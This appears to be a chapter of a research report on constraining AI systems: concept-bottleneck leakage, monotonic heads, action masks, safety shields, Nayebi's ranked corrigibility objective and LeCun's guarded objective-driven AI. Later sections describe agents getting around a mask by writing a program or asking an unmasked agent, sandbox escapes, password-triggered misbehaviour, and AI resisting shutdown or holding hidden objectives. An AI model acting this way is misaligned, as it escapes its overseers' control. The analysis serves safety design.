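Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They removed all the fours and fives, then trained an encoder to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Neither was true of any remaining digit, so the correct labels could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones, and guessing would be right half the time. Yet a head that received the scores predicted odd or even correctly 69% of the time. A digit that looks slightly like a four might score 0.02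 on "is a four" while another scores 0.001, and such small differences carry information about which digit it is.

That encoder had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced. Leakage can get worse when the encoder and head train together, because any useful information that gets through reduces the loss. In another test, a model had to say whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but it had concept scores for only two of them. Its AUC was 0.999, while a network given the true values of those two facts reached only 0.875, so the scores must have contained information about the third fact.

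Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much of the accuracy depended on leakage. They added a penalty that makes each concept's representation predictable from the concept's label alone, which removes other information. The first two data sets ask for an object's shape, but the named concepts are weak clues to it:

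| Data | Ordinary bottleneck | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object shapes (MPI3D) | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Object shapes (Shapes3D) | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Bird species | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Animal species | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the object data, nearly all of the accuracy came from information that the concepts were not supposed to contain. The named concepts are much more informative about birds and animals, so removing the extra information there lowered accuracy by only a few points. The Shapes3D result is a warning because the weak penalty removed most of the extra information that Almudévar and colleagues measured, yet accuracy was still perfect. The concept scores did not reveal the problem, since all the models identified the concepts in the object data with 100% accuracy.

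A monotonic head doesn't stop leakage. Suppose an encoder gives harmless requests a harm score of 0.1, but 0.2 if they criticise the company that runs the assistant. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so a test of the concept that uses 0.5 as its threshold finds no errors. A head that refuses every request scoring above 0.15 is monotonic in the harm score, but it refuses all criticism of the company.

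Rounding each score to yes or no would prevent this, because 0.1 and 0.2 both become "no". Rounding works best with few concepts, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together convey a surprising amount about a digit.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the list for classifying animals omits scales, a model needs some other source of information to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds well to corrections. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes also training the model to decide correctly when all its concept scores are replaced with the true values.

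A list of moral concepts is bound to be incomplete too. Harm, consent and deception don't obviously cover a broken promise that hurts nobody. The model could still take the promise into account through leakage, but the constraint on the head would not apply to information that arrives this way. The designer has to choose between a model that ignores whatever the list omits and one in which the omitted considerations can affect the decision, with no guarantee about how.

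In practice a person will correct only a few of a model's concept scores. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such corrections help. They used photographs of 200 bird species, gave each model 50 named concepts and an extra channel for other information, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 concepts improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. The head had learned to combine the concept scores, including their typical errors, with the extra channel, and a correction changed a concept score but left the extra channel the same.

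Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every correction that makes a prediction worse. As a result, the share of orders with a point where the corrections had made the prediction worse fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst deterioration fell by 92.6%. Accuracy hardly changed, from 78.2% to 78.1%. The penalty is a soft constraint, so it discourages harmful corrections but doesn't rule them out.

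A head that is monotonic by construction would at least make the direction of each correction predictable. If a reviewer raises a harm score, the model can't become more likely to help. But correcting one score can still make the decision worse if its error had cancelled out an error in another score. Suppose a model refuses when harm minus benefit exceeds 0.5, and a request it should refuse has a true harm of 0.8 and a true benefit of 0.1. If φ outputs 1.0 for harm and 0.4 for benefit, the difference is 0.6 and the model correctly refuses. If a reviewer then corrects only the harm score to 0.8, the difference falls to 0.4 and the model accepts the request.

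### Checking one component

A constrained head is arguably still worth having, because it leaves only φ to check. An unconstrained head might not respond when φ indicates harm, so a designer would have to test φ, the head, and every way they interact.

Constraining the head removes most failures when φ is accurate, but few when it isn't. Suppose an unconstrained head refuses 95% of the requests that φ flags as harmful. If φ flags 99% of harmful requests, the model accepts about 6% of them, and a constrained head reduces this to 1%. If φ flags only 70%, the model accepts 33.5%, and a constrained head reduces this to 30%.

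Some evidence suggests that the problem can be confined to φ. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added noise to images and then replaced all the concept scores with the true values. A plain concept bottleneck became as accurate on the noisy images as on the clean ones, because the corrections overwrote everything the head received. A model with richer concept representations, which let other information through, remained clearly less accurate on the noisy images even after every correction. Checking the concepts is therefore enough only if information has no other route to the decision. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed measures of leakage that strongly predict how a model responds to corrections. Designers can use these measures to look for such routes.

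A monotonic head also means the designer only has to check that φ rarely underestimates harm, because overestimates make the model refuse some harmless requests but don't make it break the norm. If φ underestimates harm too often, the designer can lower the threshold for refusal.

Tests can identify which concepts are more reliable. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) measured how much various types of image corruption changed concept scores. Most scores changed little, but the most fragile changed two to three times as much. Mostly the same concepts were fragile under every type of corruption, so a designer could avoid them without knowing which type to expect. However, a stable score can still be wrong, and a concept that is stable when a photograph is blurred may not be stable under a much larger change, such as a new kind of fraud.

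Stable concepts don't ensure stable decisions either. In *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026), a concept bottleneck's predictions were less robust than an ordinary network's, even though its concept representation changed comparatively little. The head may have magnified small changes in the concept scores. If so, a Lipschitz bound on the head would help.

The reply is weakest if φ has to do nearly all the computation. Any robust malware detector can be rewritten as a suitable feature followed by a trivial monotonic rule. A complete deception detector could be rewritten the same way, with φ detecting the deception and g adding almost nothing. To score deception, φ has to infer what the speaker believes and what the listener will conclude, so checking φ is about as hard as checking the whole model. People also disagree about what counts as deception or consent, and φ learns whichever answers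 its labels contain.

A designer can make φ easier to check by choosing a narrower concept. Almost everyone can agree on whether a message asks for a password, so the designer can collect reliable labels and measure the miss rate. But a swindler who asks for a photograph of a bank card would not trigger a rule about passwords.

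## Rules on the actions of an agent

An AI agent takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation in which it chooses the next. Some of these actions are easier to recognise than harm in a text, which takes a learned detector. An agent usually has to issue a named command to pay a bill or delete a file, and the software that runs the command can check it first. A designer can therefore forbid the command without knowing what goes on inside the network.

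### Masks, projections and shields

The simplest method is masking. A network that chooses from a short list of actions gives each one a score s and picks it with a probability proportional to e^s. Suppose an email agent scores deleting a message at 2, archiving it at 1 and leaving it alone at 0. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. A mask replaces the score for deleting with minus infinity, which makes e^s zero, and the other two probabilities rise to 73% and 27%. The probability of deleting stays at zero whatever the network's weights are. The mask must always leave at least one action available, such as doing nothing.

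Projection works for actions that consist of numbers. If the proposed action u lies outside the permitted set, the program replaces it with the nearest action inside. For a limit of the form a·u ≤ b, an action that exceeds the limit becomes

u* = u − a · (a·u − b) / ‖a‖²

Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 proposes to spend 70 on advertising and 50 on stock. Here a is (1, 1), a·u is 120 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the projection subtracts 20/2 = 10 from each amount, leaving 60 for advertising and 40 for stock. This plan is at a distance of 14.1 from the proposal, while taking all 20 from stock would give a plan at a distance of 20. If the projection is the network's last step, every function in the hypothesis class stays within the budget. The nearest permitted action may still be bad. If a stock order below 50 is useless, the projected plan wastes the 40 it spends on stock.

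*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a softer filter for norms such as fairness and privacy, which are hard to state as strict logical rules. The filter minimises the squared size of the correction plus η times the size of the remaining violation. With η = 10, it takes only 5 from each amount in the example, so the agent still overspends by 10. With η = 20, it takes 10 from each and meets the budget exactly. But the penalty limits the size of the correction however large the violation is, so if the agent proposes 160 and 140, the filter still takes only 10 from each and leaves the plan 180 over budget.

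A shield also checks where an action leads. Suppose a robot is 6 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per second. Each second it can change its speed by 1, and it then travels at the new speed for that second:

| New speed | Distance left after one second | Distance needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | blocks |
| 3 | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | allows |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | allows |

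A shield can keep a robot from hitting a wall by allowing only moves after which the robot can still stop. It blocks speeding up when that would make a crash unavoidable, even if the robot wouldn't hit the wall within the next second. The robot therefore always has a safe move at the next step and never hits the wall. Control barrier functions do the same for continuous movement by limiting each action so that the system never leaves a set of safe states.

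The proof applies to the real robot only if the model is accurate. For example, if the robot keeps its speed at 3 metres per second and the brakes then don't slow it for the first second because the floor is wet, it covers the remaining 3 metres and hits the wall at full speed.

To use a mask or a projection, the designer must know the set of permitted actions in advance. Batzorig and colleagues point out that a shield needs a formal specification of what must never happen and a model of the environment. Physics can provide that model for a robot in a warehouse, but nobody has a comparable model of how a reader will react to an email. Safe reinforcement learning, which puts the constraints into training, requires less, but it limits violations only on average over the training distribution.

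Engineers have also tried this with moral rules. Arkin's ethical governor suppresses or alters an autonomous system's lethal actions to keep them within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor still needs information, supplied or inferred, about who is a combatant.

### Ranking shutdown above the task

Accepting shutdown is easier to define than avoiding harm. Alignment researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A definition from 2015 lists five requirements: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button, doesn't try to get the button pressed, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise does its job. Under an ordinary reward, an agent that expects more reward from continuing has a reason to violate the first two.

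Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five separate scores, or heads, and adds them up with weights that rank them. The weights below are one choice that meets Nayebi's conditions, if the task score runs from −10 to 10 and any irreversible step lowers the caution score by at least 0.5:

| Head | What it rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
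| Deference | waiting for a person's approval | −1 to 1 | 100 |
| Switch access | leaving the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 70 |
| Truthfulness | making only true statements | −1 or 1 | 60 |
| Caution | keeping other options open | −1 to 0 | 50 |
| Task | doing the job | −10 to 10 | 1 |

An agent that acts without approval loses 2 × 100 = 200 points on the first head. It could gain at most 190 points elsewhere, with 120 on truthfulness, 50 on caution and 20 on the task. It can gain nothing on the second head, because waiting leaves the switch working. An agent that lies loses 120 points and could gain at most 70, and one that takes an irreversible step loses at least 25 and could gain at most 20. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and then does the task as well as those priorities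 allow.

The theorem applies to optimal policies, and a trained network may not be optimal. The ranking is fixed, but it is part of the objective, so unlike a mask, it doesn't remove forbidden actions from the hypothesis class. The agent also has to ask for approval before every action, which would make it slow to work with.

Approval helps only if the person pays attention. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible. The proof that the five heads benefit people assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever that seems better given the available information, so its guarantee doesn't protect someone who approves everything.

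### When the heads are learned

In practice, a network has to learn the heads. Nayebi proves that the chance of failure in one round is at most

C · (ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model)

Here ε_model is the largest error in the total score, ε_ctrl is how far the agent falls short of the best achievable score, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. C is 0.32 for the weights in the table. If ε_model and ε_ctrl are both 0.1, on a total score that ranges over 460 points, the bound is 16%. Wider gaps between the weights would lower the bound.

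The paper's abstract describes learning each head to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error over every possible history. A truthfulness head that is right about nearly every statement has a small average error, but scoring even one lie as true can violate that assumption. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining problem is data coverage and generalisation. Existing tests of truthfulness work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours would need richer data.

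For tasks of many rounds, Nayebi multiplies a score by a discount factor γ for each round that the agent has to wait for it. The theorem then requires every safety margin in the weights to exceed

2 · B_max · γ / (1 − γ)

where B_max is the sum of the first four weights plus the highest weighted task score. In the example, B_max is 290. The smallest margin is 5, the difference between the 25 points that an irreversible step costs and the 20 it could gain. So γ has to be below about 0.009.

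Larger weights don't help much, because they also raise B_max. The caution margin is always smaller than the weight on caution, while the rules for the weights make B_max more than 4.5 times that weight. Together, these bounds imply 9γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so no weights satisfy the theorem unless γ is below 0.1. Designers commonly set γ above 0.9, and an agent with a γ below 0.1 hardly plans ahead. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps automatically as γ approaches 1, but no gaps are wide enough once γ reaches 0.1.

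The other bounds for many rounds are also weak. The bound on failures grows more than tenfold with each extra round. A separate bound on the chance that people gradually lose control is 99.5% for a task of 100 rounds. The bound on net benefit could be positive only if the lowest expected task score exceeded the highest possible one. The theorem therefore gives little assurance beyond a single decision. The weak bounds don't show that an agent with ranked heads would behave badly on a long task, and the ranking may be a sensible design.

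### Objective-driven AI and its guardrails

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of building safety into the design. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are safe by design rather than through fine-tuning. That August, The Decoder reported that LeCun had proposed architectures that can act only towards goals people have given them, subject to guardrails. LeCun calls this objective-driven AI. The guardrails include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over or swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun thinks these guardrails would do for AI what instincts and drives do for animals.

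The design depends on a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes how a system could use such a model to search for a sequence of actions that leads to a chosen goal. AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded to develop world models, says that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun criticises current agents for being unable to predict the consequences of their actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that acting without this ability "might be dangerous".

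Such a planner is close to a shield, but it uses a learned model instead of a known one. Suppose a kitchen robot can reach across a table in 2 seconds or around it in 3, and a hardwired guardrail requires it to stay 1 metre away from people. The world model predicts that the first path passes 0.3 metres from a child and the second 1.2 metres, so the planner takes the second. But the robot has to learn to recognise a child, and if its model fails to detect this one, both paths seem to satisfy the guardrail and the planner takes the faster one.

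A world model trained only to predict might also discard some of the information about people that a guardrail needs. By LeCun's own account, the model learns a simplified representation that leaves out whatever it can't predict, and animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones.

"Subservience to humans" and "empathy" are even harder to specify than a distance. The designer has to decide whom the system should obey when two people disagree, and what it should do when obeying one person would hurt another. The designer would need a ranking like Nayebi's and learned detectors to supply the scores.

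According to a commentary published by illuminem, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told CNN that forcing AI to "submit" is misguided. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his view that AI will try to get more control. Hinton would rather give AI maternal instincts, because he sees a baby's control over its mother as the only working example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun regards this as a simplified version of objective-driven AI. The two proposals share a difficulty, since a protective instinct needs a reliable way to recognise whom to protect, as the goslings that follow a boot illustrate.

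Yoshua Bengio warns that systems which optimise for outcomes can develop hidden objectives or resist shutdown (Fortune, 2026). He proposes building a core model that has no goals and only makes honest predictions, and then building more capable systems on top of it with constraints. Guardrails depend on predictions, so an honest predictor would make them more reliable, but someone would still have to specify what the system should avoid.

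LeCun has since described a less ambitious remedy for current systems. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). Objective-driven AI was meant to replace soft constraints such as fine-tuning.

### Safe steps and unsafe sequences

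The robot's shield protects the whole journey because its rule is about states. Every permitted move from a safe state leads to another safe state, so by induction the robot never leaves the safe ones. A rule about single actions doesn't protect a whole sequence of them. For example, an agent limited to 100 per payment can still spend 4,950 by making 50 payments of 99.

The remedy is to make the rule depend on the agent's history. If the software keeps a running total and blocks any payment that would take it above 1,000, the limit applies to the payments combined as well as to each one. But the designer has to think of tracking the total beforehand, and preventing other harms may require tracking something else. For example, a spending total wouldn't detect an agent revealing a confidential report one harmless-looking sentence at a time.

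Batzorig and colleagues designed their filter for this problem, which they say earlier methods neglect by judging each action separately. They score a whole course of action by adding up the violations at each step. But if none of the 50 payments breaks a rule, the sum is zero. The filter would catch the overspending only if one of its rules already referred to the running total.

Guarantees can also fail when several constrained agents work together. Suppose two of the robots approach each other at 3 metres per second from 6 metres apart, and each shield treats the other robot as a fixed wall. Each shield allows its robot to keep its speed because 3 metres should remain after one second, just enough for the robot to stop. But both robots cover 3 metres in that second, so they collide. For groups, Batzorig and colleagues therefore add separate terms for violations by each agent, each pair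 and the whole group. The designer could prevent this collision by including a term for the distance between the robots.

An agent can use tools to get around a rule on one model. If a mask removes the "delete file" command but the agent may run programs, the agent can write a program that deletes the file. It might also ask another agent without the mask to delete it. The rule has to apply at a point that every attempt to delete the file passes through, such as the file system's permissions.

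LeCun blames poor containment for recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said that the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, better boundaries might have prevented the attack without any change to the model. But his explanation also means that acting only towards a given objective was not enough to keep the agents safe, because their safety depended on guardrails that people had built badly.

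### Removing the constraint

Anyone who can edit the program can remove a mask, although fine-tuning can't. The email agent's network still computes a score of 2 for deleting a message, so without the mask the agent goes back to deleting 67% of the time. Training with the mask on may leave the network with a strong tendency to delete, because the agent never deletes anything and so never receives a penalty for it.

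A constraint that applies to every layer can also be removed. If a monotonic network uses |w| in place of each weight w, someone can copy the values of |w| into an ordinary network of the same shape. The copy computes the same function, but further training can make its weights negative. The constraint therefore offers no protection against people who can change the code.

A successor trained to imitate a constrained network may learn to behave like it, but the original's guarantee applies only if the successor has the same constraint. Nayebi therefore requires every agent that a corrigible agent creates to have the same five heads.

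Inspecting a replaced or altered agent would not always work, because Nayebi proves that no program can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes an arbitrary program and builds an agent that does nothing while the program runs and violates corrigibility once it finishes. A program that could always tell whether such an agent will violate corrigibility could also tell whether any program will ever finish, which is impossible by the undecidability of the halting problem.

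The proof applies to arbitrary agents, so inspectors could avoid its result by accepting only certain kinds, such as networks with a built-in constraint. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept such a restriction, and proposes checking agents over a limited number of steps with a fast randomised procedure. However, trial runs can miss rare behaviour. An agent that misbehaves only when it correctly guesses a 128-bit password has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of misbehaving in any given run, but an attacker who knows the password could trigger the misbehaviour at will.

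An agent might also help to protect its own constraint. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that removes an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. In Holtman's model, the agent gains an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman warns that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.
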